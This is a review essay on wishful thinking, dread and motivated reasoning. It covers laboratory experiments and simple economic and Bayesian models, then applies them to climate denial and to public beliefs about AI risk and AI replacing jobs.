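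Bar-Hillel and Budescu also tried more realistic questions. People gave higher probabilities to an outcome in a short story if it would win them a ticket for a $75 lottery, but not when the outcome was a movement of 20 points or more in the Dow Jones share index. In *Predicting World Cup Results* (2008), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next match, and those people rated the team's chances more highly. A follow-up experiment suggested that this was because the promise had drawn their attention to the team, rather than because they wanted it to win.

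*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews the experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not control. In many of them, people drew from a pack in which they knew the proportion of marked cards. The odds that they predicted a marked card were about 2.3 times as high when it would win them something as when it would make them lose something. But when researchers asked for a probability or a degree of confidence, the average effect of desire was practically zero (0.01 standard deviations). In more realistic settings, such as a darts contest between two teams, the average effect on probabilities was small (0.20 standard deviations), and it was based on five experiments with very different results.

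Predictions may be more hopeful than probability estimates because people guess in favor of what they want while still judging the odds realistically. Someone who knows that half the cards are marked has no basis for predicting whether the next one will be, and may as well name the outcome they would like. Windschitl et al. (2010) found support for this explanation. Survey answers about whether a disaster *will* happen may therefore reflect hope that answers about its probability would not. Hopeful guessing cannot fully explain the shock experiment, though, because participants' stated confidence shifted along with their answers.

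People who act on their hopes can still mislead others. Seybert and Bloomfield ran laboratory markets in which people bet more heavily on events they wanted. Other traders took the heavy bets as a sign that the bettors had good information and became too optimistic.

Much of the everyday evidence for wishful thinking shows only that hopes and expectations go together. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Desire may have caused some of this, but the two groups had also heard different things, and some voters may have joined the side they expected to win. *Hope Over Experience* comes closer to testing whether desire changes expectations. It reports forecasts that American football fans made every week of the 2008 season. The fans kept favouring their own teams despite rewards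 for accuracy and months of results, but they had not been assigned those teams at random, so something other than desire could still explain the bias.

Surveys in which most people rate their own risk of disease as below average are even weaker evidence. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, argues that statistical artefacts can produce this result without any bias. Suppose one person in a hundred carries a gene that causes a disease, nobody else can get it, and everyone knows their own status. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the carrier circles +3 and the other 99 circle −1. The average answer is −0.96, which looks like collective optimism even though all hundred people have placed themselves on the correct side of the average.

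### A model of beliefs that hurt

Economists have tried to explain why anyone would adopt a comforting belief that the evidence does not support. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. A person's evidence supports a probability *p* that something terrible will happen, but they can persuade themselves of a different probability, *q*. Believing in the danger hurts by an amount *Dq*, where *D* measures how much they dread it. Departing from the evidence has a cost too, since it leads to bad decisions and takes some effort. Let that cost be (*c*/2)(*q* − *p*)², which is tiny for a slight departure and grows quickly for larger ones. The person settles on the *q* that minimises the total:

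*Dq* + (*c*/2)(*q* − *p*)²

A slight increase in *q* changes the first cost at the rate *D* and the second at the rate *c*(*q* − *p*). At the minimum these add up to zero, so

*q* = *p* − *D*/*c*

With *p* = 0.20, *D* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.5, belief falls from 20% to 10%. With the same *D* and *c*, the model subtracts 10 percentage points from any starting belief, stopping at zero. Someone whose evidence supported only 5% would come to believe there was no danger.

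Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker introduced the idea that people trade the comfort of a belief against the worse decisions it leads to, and Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled the cost of deceiving oneself. Engelmann and colleagues combined these ideas in a model of the same form, in which *c* increases with the reward for accuracy and the clarity of the evidence. The bias should therefore shrink when the evidence is clearer or the reward is larger, and grow when the outcome is worse.

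Only the prediction about clarity was well supported. Higher pay reduced the bias only where people could use it to get better evidence, and worse outcomes had no clear effect. When the possible loss rose from 10p to £5, people's self-rated anxiety rose from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, but the gap in accuracy grew by less than 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest a different model, in which people can easily deceive themselves, but only within the limits of the evidence. If the evidence is compatible with anything from a 10% to a 30% chance of the dreaded outcome, they will believe 10% whether they are uneasy or terrified. On this account, a person with a very strong motive for denial need not be more biased than a person with a mild one, and the vagueness of the evidence is a better guide than the strength of the motive to how biased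 either could be.

### Poisoned apples

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, found the opposite effect with a story about an orchard. Online participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree, and learned that the yellow trees bore bad fruit. Some were told that the bad apples were only sour, while others were told that they were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter kept picking fruit despite his warnings. Participants estimated the chance that she would get a bad apple if she picked from a tree at random. Both groups saw the same three grids, in which yellow cells made up under 5%, exactly half, or over 90%.

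Estimates were higher when the apples were deadly, both in the first experiment and in two repetitions. The statistics in Harris's thesis, which describes the experiments at length, imply a difference of about 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 3 in each of the others. Any difference is surprising, because the story was obviously made up and the true proportion was on the screen.

Harris then tried a story about a pilot who is running out of fuel and has to drop a bomb. It would land either safely in a river or on the land around it, which was a crowded city for some participants and empty fields for others. Participants who read about the city did not think the bomb was more likely to hit land than those who read about the fields, in either of the two versions Harris ran. Harris suspected this was because no decision could now change where the bomb fell, whereas the farmer could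 still keep his daughter out of the orchard.

To test this, Harris and his colleagues reused the poisoned apple scenario. They told some participants that the farmer had already taken every feasible step. Others read that he was considering an electric fence, which carried a small risk to the girl, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates averaged about 3 points higher.

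A final experiment varied both severity and control in a story about debris falling from military training flights. People gave higher estimates of the chance that debris would hit a town than that it would hit wasteland, but only if the air force was still choosing where to train. Harris had predicted this pattern, and a test of that specific pattern supported it, but the more general test of whether severity mattered more when someone had control was not statistically significant. It is therefore plausible, but not firmly established, that control matters.

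Participants who read about the fence also had a new reason to be careful, because a worried father was asking for their help. They may have given him a higher number than they believed. The experiments recorded only the number people reported, so they can't show whether participants believed the higher number out of fear or gave it only to be cautious.

### Why a cautious adviser might say 18%

Harris and his colleagues explain their results by asymmetric loss, meaning that understating a grave danger often does more harm than overstating it. In a second illustration, with invented numbers, an adviser thinks the probability of a flood is between 0 and 20%, with every value in that range equally plausible. The town council wants a single figure. Each percentage point by which she understates the probability does 9 units of harm, and each point by which she overstates it does 1 unit.

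Suppose she begins at 10%, the middle of her range. Adding a point would save 9 units if the true figure is higher and waste 1 if it is lower. Both are equally likely, so she would gain 4 units on average. She should keep adding points until she reaches 18%, where there is only a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is higher. The expected saving from another point is then 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which equals the expected waste of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

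If the two errors were equally bad, her best answer would be 10%. It would also be close to 10% if she knew enough to narrow her range to between 9% and 11%, where the same calculation gives 10.8%. Christoffersen and Diebold (1994), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, work out the best prediction for losses in general and note that problems of this kind arise in many fields.

The adviser still thinks, on average, that the probability of a flood is 10%. But the council may take her 18% as a plain estimate and add its own caution. Suppose a flood barrier costs 1 unit and would prevent 8 units of damage, so it is worth building only if the probability of a flood is above 12.5%. The council would build it on hearing 18%, even though it is not worth building at 10%. Anyone who warns the public, including about AI, can cause this kind of double counting.

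She could avoid it by reporting her whole range and leaving the caution to the council, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do. The caution then affects the threshold for action instead of the estimate. *When should the fire alarm go off*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a low threshold is sensible when danger and safety are hard to tell apart and a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

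### Arousal and memory

A dreaded outcome might also seem more likely for reasons unrelated to caution. In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) proposed that people with a stake in an event become aroused and mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. He found this effect for both desirable and undesirable events across four studies, and suggested that pessimism may be as common as optimism.

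Vosgerau's idea fits the father's case, since his estimate rose while he was reading and had nothing to decide. It is harder to reconcile with the shock experiment. Waiting for a painful shock is arousing, so the threatening patterns should have seemed more common, but participants reported them less often. Arousal may affect some judgments, but it can't be a general explanation of how fear changes probability estimates.

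Memory is another possible cause. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* presents a model in which people remember an experience more strongly the further its value is from what they are used to. A terrible accident would then be easier to recall than an ordinary journey, and would seem more frequent than it is. If vivid stories work the same way, the father could overestimate the danger without any motive to.

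### Whether anyone can still act

The two models suggest that denial soothes and does little harm when nobody can do anything about the outcome, but that when precautions are possible, denial becomes harmful and overstatement protects. In the first model, the chance to take precautions raises *c*, because a false belief may now stop a person from taking them. With *c* at 5 instead of 0.5, denial lowers belief only from 20% to 19%. In the second model, the adviser's 18% makes sense only because the council can still act on it.

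The experiments fit the rule, up to a point:

| | Nobody can prevent the outcome | Somebody could still act |
|---|---|---|
| Real shock or loss of money | Seems less likely (Engelmann and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Disaster in a story | No clear change (Harris) | Estimates are higher (Harris and colleagues) |

The two clear effects differ in control, but also in whether the threat was real. The shocks hurt, while people have little reason to dread harm to an imaginary orchard. This may be why uncontrollable disasters in stories did not lower estimates, when the first model would otherwise predict that they would. Because the shock and orchard experiments differ in both ways, comparing them can't show that control reverses the effect of dread. To test that, an experimenter would need to threaten people with real shocks and let some of them pay to prevent one. Engelmann and colleagues propose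 much the same test.

The rule also leaves out how people feel about the precaution. If they dislike it, solution aversion could lower their belief in the danger just when they can do something about it.

All these effects are small. The orchard story raised estimates by 3 to 5 points, and the shocks lowered the average belief by about 1.5. The shifts may differ in size for a question about the far future, where evidence is much vaguer and the stakes are enormous. They could be larger, because vagueness allowed more bias in the laboratory. But the experiments don't justify attributing the whole difference between one person's 1% and another's 50% to fear.

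### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a comforting belief through information avoidance, which means choosing not to learn something free and useful because it may be unwelcome. Engelmann and colleagues cite research by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey on people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease. Before testing, these people were optimistic about their health but reluctant to take the genetic test that would have settled the question.

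In the first model, self-deception can make a test unattractive. Take again the person whose evidence supports 20% but who believes 10%. Her dread lowers her utility by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and departing from the evidence lowers it by another 0.0025, for a total loss of 0.0075. A conclusive test would force her to believe the result. She would have a 20% chance of learning the worst, with a loss of 0.05, and an 80% chance of complete relief, so her average loss would be 0.010. She will refuse the test unless the result is useful enough to make up the difference. If she had believed the 20% her evidence supports, her loss from dread would already have been 0.010, and the test would not have made her worse off on average.

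Real refusals to be tested are hard to interpret. When Oster and her colleagues published their work in 2013, no treatment could slow Huntington's disease, so a person might reasonably have seen little use in knowing. Engelmann and colleagues also point out that nobody had varied people's motives experimentally, so their optimism before testing may not have been wishful thinking.

Precautions do exist for people with BRCA1 mutations, which greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Yet some members of affected families decline that test too, which we wouldn't expect from a simple rule about control. Lerman and colleagues reported adverse psychological effects among those who declined, so refusing to know doesn't reliably bring comfort. It also doesn't have to involve a false belief. A man whose father had Huntington's disease can refuse the test and still believe, correctly, that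 his chance of having inherited it is one in two.

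## Is it dread, or only different prior beliefs?

A person who has no preference about whether a claim is true can reject it just as someone who dreads it might. Their other beliefs may make it implausible, or they may distrust the speaker. Many experiments on motivated reasoning can't rule out these explanations. In Campbell and Kay's, for example, Republicans doubted a warming estimate more when it came with a call for regulation.

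### A sceptic with nothing at stake

Suppose a man thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain solvent causes cancer. He doesn't use it, owns no shares in the firm that makes it and has no views on regulation. A laboratory then reports that the solvent is dangerous. He knows that the laboratory's tests flag 80% of dangerous chemicals and 20% of harmless ones, so the report is four times as likely if the solvent is dangerous as it is if the solvent is harmless.

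Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, tells him to multiply his odds by that ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

His old odds were 3 to 7. Multiplying by 4 gives 12 to 7, which is a probability of 63%.

Now suppose he hears the same thing from a group campaigning to ban the solvent. He thinks there is an even chance that the group is as careful as the laboratory. Otherwise, it would call the solvent dangerous whatever the tests showed. If the solvent is dangerous, he would expect such a report 90% of the time, halfway between 80% and 100%. If it is harmless, he would expect one 60% of the time, halfway between 20% and 100%. The ratio is now only 1.5, so his odds rise to 4.5 to 7, or 39%.

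If an experimenter gave one group of such people the laboratory's report and another group the report from the campaigners demanding a ban, belief would be 24 points lower in the second group. This would look just like solution aversion, even though nobody in the experiment minded a ban.

Starting points matter too. Someone who began at 5% would reach only 17% after hearing from the neutral laboratory, and might reasonably suspect a faulty test, just as an adult whose bathroom scale reads 20 kilograms blames the scale. Similarly, a listener may discount a warning about AI because it comes from a company that sells AI or a campaigner who wants to halt it, without caring which of them is right.

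Motive may still play a part. Someone who hates bans may be quicker to suspect the people who call for them, and then the distrust comes from the motive. The example shows only that we can't tell from the gap in belief which explanation is correct.

### Why the usual experiments can't separate the two

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath applied this objection to climate research in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They argued that the findings could be explained equally well if people on both sides are trying to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) similarly concludes that earlier work on party politics, taken as a whole, does not justify the claim that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable.

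Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, pointed out that two common experimental designs may change how much readers want to believe information, but also change how credible it is to them. In "outcome switching", researchers describe the same methods to everyone but vary whether the result suits the reader's politics. A surprising result gives readers a reason to doubt the methods. In "party cues", researchers keep the information the same but vary which side endorses it. An endorsement from people they trust gives readers a reason to accept the claim.

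Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it can't separate the effects of two things that the treatment changes together. In Campbell and Kay's study, the proposed remedy may have changed both what readers wanted to be true and what they thought of the writer.

The political scientist Andrew Little (2021) showed in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* that, under a natural model of motivated belief, every motivated person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence. In a simple version of the argument, one person has evidence that supports a 50% chance of some danger, but her dread multiplies the odds by 3/7 whenever she forms a belief, so she puts the chance at 30%. Another person feels no dread and puts it at 30% because of what he has read. When both hear a report with a likelihood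 ratio of 4, her odds become 1 × 4 × 3/7 and his become 3/7 × 4, so both put the chance at 63%. A second report of the same strength takes both to 87%, and their beliefs will stay identical after any further report they both hear.

On this model, comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same news can't reveal motivated reasoning, and showing that a person's response obeys Bayes' rule can't rule it out. But the woman's dread acts like a mistaken prior belief, so enough evidence will overcome it. Dread would do more lasting damage if it made her ignore unwelcome reports, but it would also be easier to detect.

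Prior beliefs can strongly affect conclusions even where it is hard to imagine the reasoner wishing for a particular answer. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI systems sets of invented health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were identical, but Yang labelled the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". The systems found harm most often under the alcohol label, which they had already rated the most likely cause, and least often under the vaccination label. Some also ran more analyses or chose different statistical models depending on the label. Yang treats this as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, but the paper's definition requires only a search slanted towards existing beliefs. An AI system has no obvious stake in whether alcohol is harmless, so a slanted search is weak evidence that anyone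 dreads the answer.

### Pay for accuracy, and a message that carries no news

Researchers often pay participants for correct answers, which discourages people from giving answers they don't believe just to support their side. Payment can't separate motive from prior beliefs, because a sincere sceptic will give the sceptical answer however much money is offered.

Another approach is to give people evidence of known reliability, so that researchers can calculate how much their beliefs should change. *Bayesian or biased?* did this with partisan questions. It compared the calculated change with the actual one and found little evidence that more analytical people were more politically biased. But people in such experiments tend to respond too weakly to any evidence, which can hide a small effect of motive. In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) lists eight such studies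 of good and bad news. Three found that people respond more to good news, and five did not.

Thaler avoided the problem by using a message from which a person with no preferred answer should learn nothing. Participants first answered a factual question, such as what the American murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, by choosing a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was greater, or less, than their guess. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants had to judge which.

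Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess should expect both True News and Fake News to send the message "greater" half the time. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, whatever the person believed beforehand, because their guess already reflects their prior beliefs. Participants also knew how reliable each source was, so they had no reason to distrust one side's messages more than the other's.

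The 897 people who preferred one party rated a message as more likely to be true when it suited their party, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The bias appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and a preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main result. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, ratings fell between those for welcome and unwelcome political news.

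*The Fake News Effect* also addresses the suspicion that people were just cheering for their party. Cheering would affect the first guess as much as any later answer, so it wouldn't explain why people who could guess again moved more readily in their party's direction. It is harder to rule out that the second screen made people think again and remember more facts that favoured their side. People spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones, which is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out.

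This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but it concerns party loyalty, which a person can have without dreading anything. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) comes closer to dread. Its two experiments, with more than 1,500 people, applied the same method to questions with a happier and a sadder answer, such as how many children survive leukaemia for five years or how many people die in armed conflicts.

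People rated good news about the world 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. In the first experiment, they favoured news that suited their party by 5.3 points and news that they themselves had done well by 8.5 points. The method could evidently detect motivated reasoning, but it did not detect any when the news was about whether the world was better or worse.

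That result seems to conflict with the electric shock experiment, in which people were less likely to recognise a pattern that threatened them. The results may differ because the shocks would hurt the participants themselves, while the leukaemia question was about other people's children. Loss of control over AI would harm both the person judging the risk and everyone else, so neither experiment is a close match. Still, the null result is a reason not to assume that people disbelieve a claim simply because it is horrible.

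### Learning which side to argue

People seldom learn from real news whether the truth is above or below their best guess. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) instead tests for motivated reasoning with ordinary political arguments. If someone follows Bayes' rule, the order in which they receive two pieces of information doesn't affect their final belief. But a piece that creates a motive can distort how people read the other piece only if they see the motivating one first.

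In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot proposals, such as ranked-choice voting in Colorado. For each proposal, they saw a reason for or against it and learned which party's politicians supported it. An endorsement from people's own party raised their support by about 12 points, roughly twice the effect of replacing a reason against the proposal with one in favour. The endorsement mattered no more when people saw it before the reason than when they saw it afterwards. The estimated difference was −0.8 points, and the data exclude an increase of more than about one point. This counts against motivated reasoning, which is how many researchers would have explained the effect of the endorsement. People may simply have thought that their own party was usually right.

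In the second study, instead of using an endorsement, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned another 1,500 people to argue for or against each proposal, and paid a bonus for persuasive arguments. People assigned to argue in favour ended up 7.1 points more supportive than those assigned to argue against if they learned their side after reading the information, and 11.8 points more supportive if they learned it beforehand. Those who learned their side early and those who learned it late had the same kinds of information by the end, so knowing their side seems to have changed how people read it.

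This experiment comes closer to isolating a motive than the party studies do, because a random draw decided which conclusion would be convenient. But it measured support for a policy, not belief in a fact. Little and Nunnari speculate that activists and politicians, who argue often, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. They tested neither group, but the idea is plausible for anyone whose job is to defend one side, including in disputes over AI.

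### Twenty dollars from the climate

The largest direct test of motivated climate denial found no evidence of it. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, surveyed 4,000 US adults, matched to the population by age, sex, income, region and education. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected any data.

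One experiment tested whether people deny climate change to excuse their own behaviour. About 800 participants could give $20 to a climate charity or keep it. Another 800 could only divide $20 between two climate charities, so they had nothing to excuse. Both groups then faced a surprise question about how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent warming. They could earn up to $4 for an accurate answer. If people excuse selfishness by doubting the science, those who could keep the money should have given higher numbers.

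Two more groups of about 800 faced the same choices about the money, but then chose one of two videos to watch instead of answering the question. One video presented the scientific consensus and the other disputed it. A fifth group learned about the videos before deciding what to do with the money, so they could anticipate having an excuse.

| Outcome | Group with more reason or room for an excuse | Comparison group | *P* |
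|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of scientists in 100 thought to doubt human causation | 33.3 | 35.6 | 0.155 |
| Share choosing the slanted video | 49.7% | 51.5% | 0.493 |
| Share keeping the $20 | 44.0% (knew about the videos) | 41.1% (did not know) | 0.250 |

About 41% of those who could take the money took it, so a large minority had something to excuse. But the first two differences were in the opposite direction from the prediction, and none was statistically significant. For the question about scientists, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 fewer doubters per 100 scientists to 0.8 more. If only the people who took the money distorted their beliefs, the top of that range would mean their answers shifted by about 2 scientists in 100.

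The questions were sensitive enough to detect political differences. Among people who couldn't keep the money, Republicans' estimates of the number of doubters averaged 13 higher than Democrats', and 60% of Republicans chose the slanted video, compared with 39% of Democrats. People who already doubt climate science also have less reason to give to a climate charity, which could explain why people who kept the money chose that video more often than people who didn't. Without the comparison group, their choice would have looked like an excuse for keeping it.

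Stoetzer and Zimmermann found, in an analysis they had not planned, that the chance to keep the money made the median estimate 5 scientists lower. They suggest that some people who resisted the temptation became more convinced of the consensus, which could have offset a distortion among those who gave in and hidden it in the average. Democrats also gave somewhat higher estimates when they could keep the money, and Republicans somewhat lower ones, but neither change was significant on its own.

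Stoetzer and Zimmermann offer two explanations for the null result. Motive may matter little here, perhaps because people think harming the climate is acceptable and so need no excuse for it. Or the important motive may be group loyalty, which the experiment did not vary. IZA's *What motivates climate change denial?* (2024), a summary from the institute where Zimmermann is research director, says the study gives some indication that group loyalty is the explanation. That is a generous reading, because the evidence is mostly that the two parties disagree, which different prior beliefs would also produce.

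The motive was also weak. The researchers paid one participant in ten. In the two groups that answered the question about scientists, a random draw then decided whether the donation or the answer would count, so keeping the $20 was worth about $1 on average. Participants could also have used another excuse, such as telling themselves that $20 makes no difference to the climate, and the survey would not have recorded it.

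Most importantly, the study tested whether people make excuses for selfishness, not whether they doubt a problem because they dislike a policy. Participants didn't read about a carbon tax or a ban. The result weakens the general case that self-interest biases beliefs about the climate, but Campbell and Kay's claim could be true even if people never deny warming to justify keeping $20.

### What a decisive experiment must hold fixed

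According to Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, scholars now mostly agree that a valid test has to manipulate the wish itself, and nobody has yet done so cleanly. For solution aversion, this means changing how unwelcome the remedy is while keeping the evidence, the speaker's apparent honesty and the apparent size of the problem the same. This is difficult because people usually infer something about the speaker from the proposed remedy.

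Assigning the dreaded consequence by coin toss would separate the effect of dread from that of prior beliefs. Suppose an experimenter asks people to rank several remedies for a contaminated water supply, each requiring a real sacrifice from them, such as part of their pay or an hour of dull work. Everyone then reads the same laboratory report and estimates the level of contamination. Before they make the estimate, a coin tossed in front of them decides whether a high level would trigger a remedy they hate or one they can accept. Because the remedy is random, they can't infer anything from it about the laboratory or the water.

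The experimenter should ask each person for a numerical estimate before and after the report. Participants should earn money for accuracy and must know that their answers can't affect whether the remedy goes ahead. Otherwise they could sensibly understate the level to avoid the remedy. The penalty for guessing too high or too low also has to be the same for everyone, or an honest but cautious person might adjust their estimate. The experiment also needs a group with no remedy, as a replication of Campbell and Kay's study would.

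Finally, half the participants should see the coin toss before reading the report and half afterwards, as in Little and Nunnari's studies. If those who drew the hated remedy gave lower estimates, and the gap was wider among those who saw the toss first, neither prior beliefs nor distrust of the laboratory would explain the pattern.

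## Does the public misread evidence about AI in this way?

Most research on public attitudes to AI records what people fear or want. Researchers seldom give people evidence and check whether they interpret it correctly. Hemesath and Tepe (2025) did this in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, which reports two preregistered experiments with German adults, 1,692 in the first and 2,464 in the second.

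### Reading a table about parking permits

In the first experiment, participants read about a survey of people who had applied for a resident's parking permit, and had to say which of two ways of processing applications the applicants rated better. A table showed 348 satisfied and 98 dissatisfied applicants under the first, and 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied under the second. The first has more satisfied applicants, but the second has a higher satisfaction rate, 83% against 78%, so a hasty reader will choose the wrong one.

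Some participants saw these figures labelled as two municipalities, A and B, while others saw the same figures labelled as specialized clerks and artificial intelligence. The AI had the better rate in some tables, and the clerks did in others. Everyone had already answered questions about their feelings towards AI, such as how exciting or sinister they found it.

Those feelings made no difference when the labels were A and B. Compared with people who saw A and B, people who saw the other labels were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer if their feelings strongly suited it, and more than 20 points less likely if their feelings strongly opposed it. The analysis pools the tables that favoured AI with those that favoured clerks, so it can't show whether AI's critics or its enthusiasts misread the tables more.

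The second experiment used tables about dangerous faults in self-driving cars and about forecasts of which prisoners would reoffend. The results for cars resembled those for parking permits. On the tables about prisoners, people did worse when the correct answer went against their feelings, but no better when it matched their feelings.

Hemesath and Tepe also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. Regulation is the closest thing in their study to a dreaded remedy, because people who hate it have a reason to want AI to perform well. Views on regulation hardly affected accuracy in the parking permit case, and their effect in the car case was doubtful. In the prisoner case, they lowered accuracy by up to 15 points when the correct answer was unwelcome.

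That looks like weak evidence for solution aversion, but the test was also weak. Answers to the questions about regulation were barely related to one another, so Hemesath and Tepe used only one question, and a single question measures an attitude poorly. They found stronger effects with another question, which asked whether each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves. Also, nothing in the tables suggested that a bad result for AI would lead to regulation, so participants may not have connected the two.

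Different prior beliefs could also explain much of the effect of feelings. Only 52% of answers about parking permits were correct, barely better than guessing, so many participants probably never worked out the percentages. Someone who can't make sense of the table but believes that clerks usually do better than software has a sensible reason to pick the clerks. Someone else may redo the arithmetic only when what they first see in the table surprises them. Hemesath and Tepe accept that participants may have treated the table as evidence they could doubt, and propose varying who carried out the evaluation.

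Participants also had to choose between two answers without stating their confidence, so some may have guessed in favour of what they liked without firmly believing it, as in the experiments with marked cards. The tables were about services that AI could already provide or soon would, such as parking permits. People who misread these tables may or may not also misjudge the risk of losing control over AI.

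### What people think is essentially human

Turing's "heads in the sand" objector denies that machines can think. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin have found a milder response, in which people attach more importance to whatever machines seem to lack. They call this the AI effect in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. According to Stanford's business school, where Monin works, about 800 people in the main test read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human.

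People who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes such as personality, morality and relationships. They did not give lower ratings to logic, memory or language, which people already thought AI shared with humans.

None of this is a factual error, because what is essential to being human is partly a question of values. It could lead to one if people then assumed that machines can never have what is essential to humans, as the translator did when she decided that translation needs a soul. The ratings don't show whether anyone made that assumption. Santoro and Monin collected them before ChatGPT appeared, and they wonder whether people who now use such systems every day still feel threatened.

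Contact with AI doesn't always make people defend human uniqueness. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that machines with social and emotional abilities led people to judge other people as less human and treat them worse. The opposite happened when the machines had abilities that people don't have.

People react more strongly to AI's creative work. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) cites research by Millet and colleagues in which these reactions were strongest among people who think only humans are creative. But someone can find a machine's painting disgusting or inauthentic and still accept that a machine painted it.

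### Workers whose jobs are at risk

If dread of losing work made people doubt what AI can do, the workers with the most to lose should doubt it most. Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?*, with support from the AI company Google DeepMind. Of those in work, 37% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. The figure was 40% among white-collar workers and 29% among manual and service workers.

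Studies of AI's abilities have also found white-collar jobs to be more exposed, so workers seem to have a fair idea of who is at risk. This is evidence against widespread denial, but it doesn't rule out a smaller distortion. White-collar workers might, for example, be saying 40% when the evidence supports 60%, and nobody yet knows the right figure.

Jacobs also sorted workers by what they value in their jobs. Those who most valued status or the company of colleagues were more worried about AI's threat to their own job than those who worked mainly for pay. Wishful thinking would predict the reverse if they also had more to lose. British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, which might be wishful, but Danish and Indian workers thought the opposite. (The Indian sample came mostly from educated, urban workers.)

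People can also adjust to a threat without denying it. Jacobs asked workers what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to quit their jobs. Those who thought AI was more likely to replace them asked for less. They may have begun to detach from the job, or reasoned that a job that won't last is worth less. Jacobs notes that pessimism might also explain both why they expected to be replaced and why they asked for less.

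Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, came closer to comparing workers' beliefs with a benchmark. They asked 1,500 American workers how much each of their tasks would need them to collaborate with an AI system, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Workers called for more human involvement than the experts did on 47.5% of the 844 tasks, and for the same amount on 26.9%. Editing was the only occupation in which workers said most tasks needed continuous human involvement.

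Either fear of losing a job or knowledge of the job could produce this gap. An editor may know about difficulties that an AI researcher has never met. The researcher may also have a motive to rate AI systems highly, because building them is their living. Shao and colleagues treat the workers' ratings as wishes, although workers were asked what a task would need. They report that workers were less keen to automate tasks when they worried about losing their jobs (a correlation of −0.22), but this doesn't show that worry changes what workers think AI can do.

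Workers' own explanations don't show whether dread of AI's consequences distorts their beliefs about its abilities. Among the 28% who spoke negatively about using AI in their work, 45% mentioned distrust of its accuracy or abilities and 23% mentioned losing their jobs. Distrust may really have been the more common reason, but saying that AI makes mistakes is also easier to defend to others than saying that you don't want it to be good at your work.

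A blind test would help to separate fear from knowledge. Researchers could ask translators and accountants to grade translations and tax returns, some by people and some by AI, with the labels "human" and "AI" attached at random. They would also have to measure separately how well each group expected AI to do this work. If the two groups had similar expectations of AI in each field, but each marked down work labelled "AI" mainly in its own field, fear for their jobs would be a better explanation than a general distrust of AI.

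### Warnings about extinction

The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised and the essay in Noema suggested that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

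Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third, their ratings were 0.11 points higher than the control group's, a difference that chance could easily explain. People thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

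The experiments therefore give little support to the claim that such warnings distract the public. They don't show whether warnings take up newspaper space or legislators' time, which is also part of the complaint.

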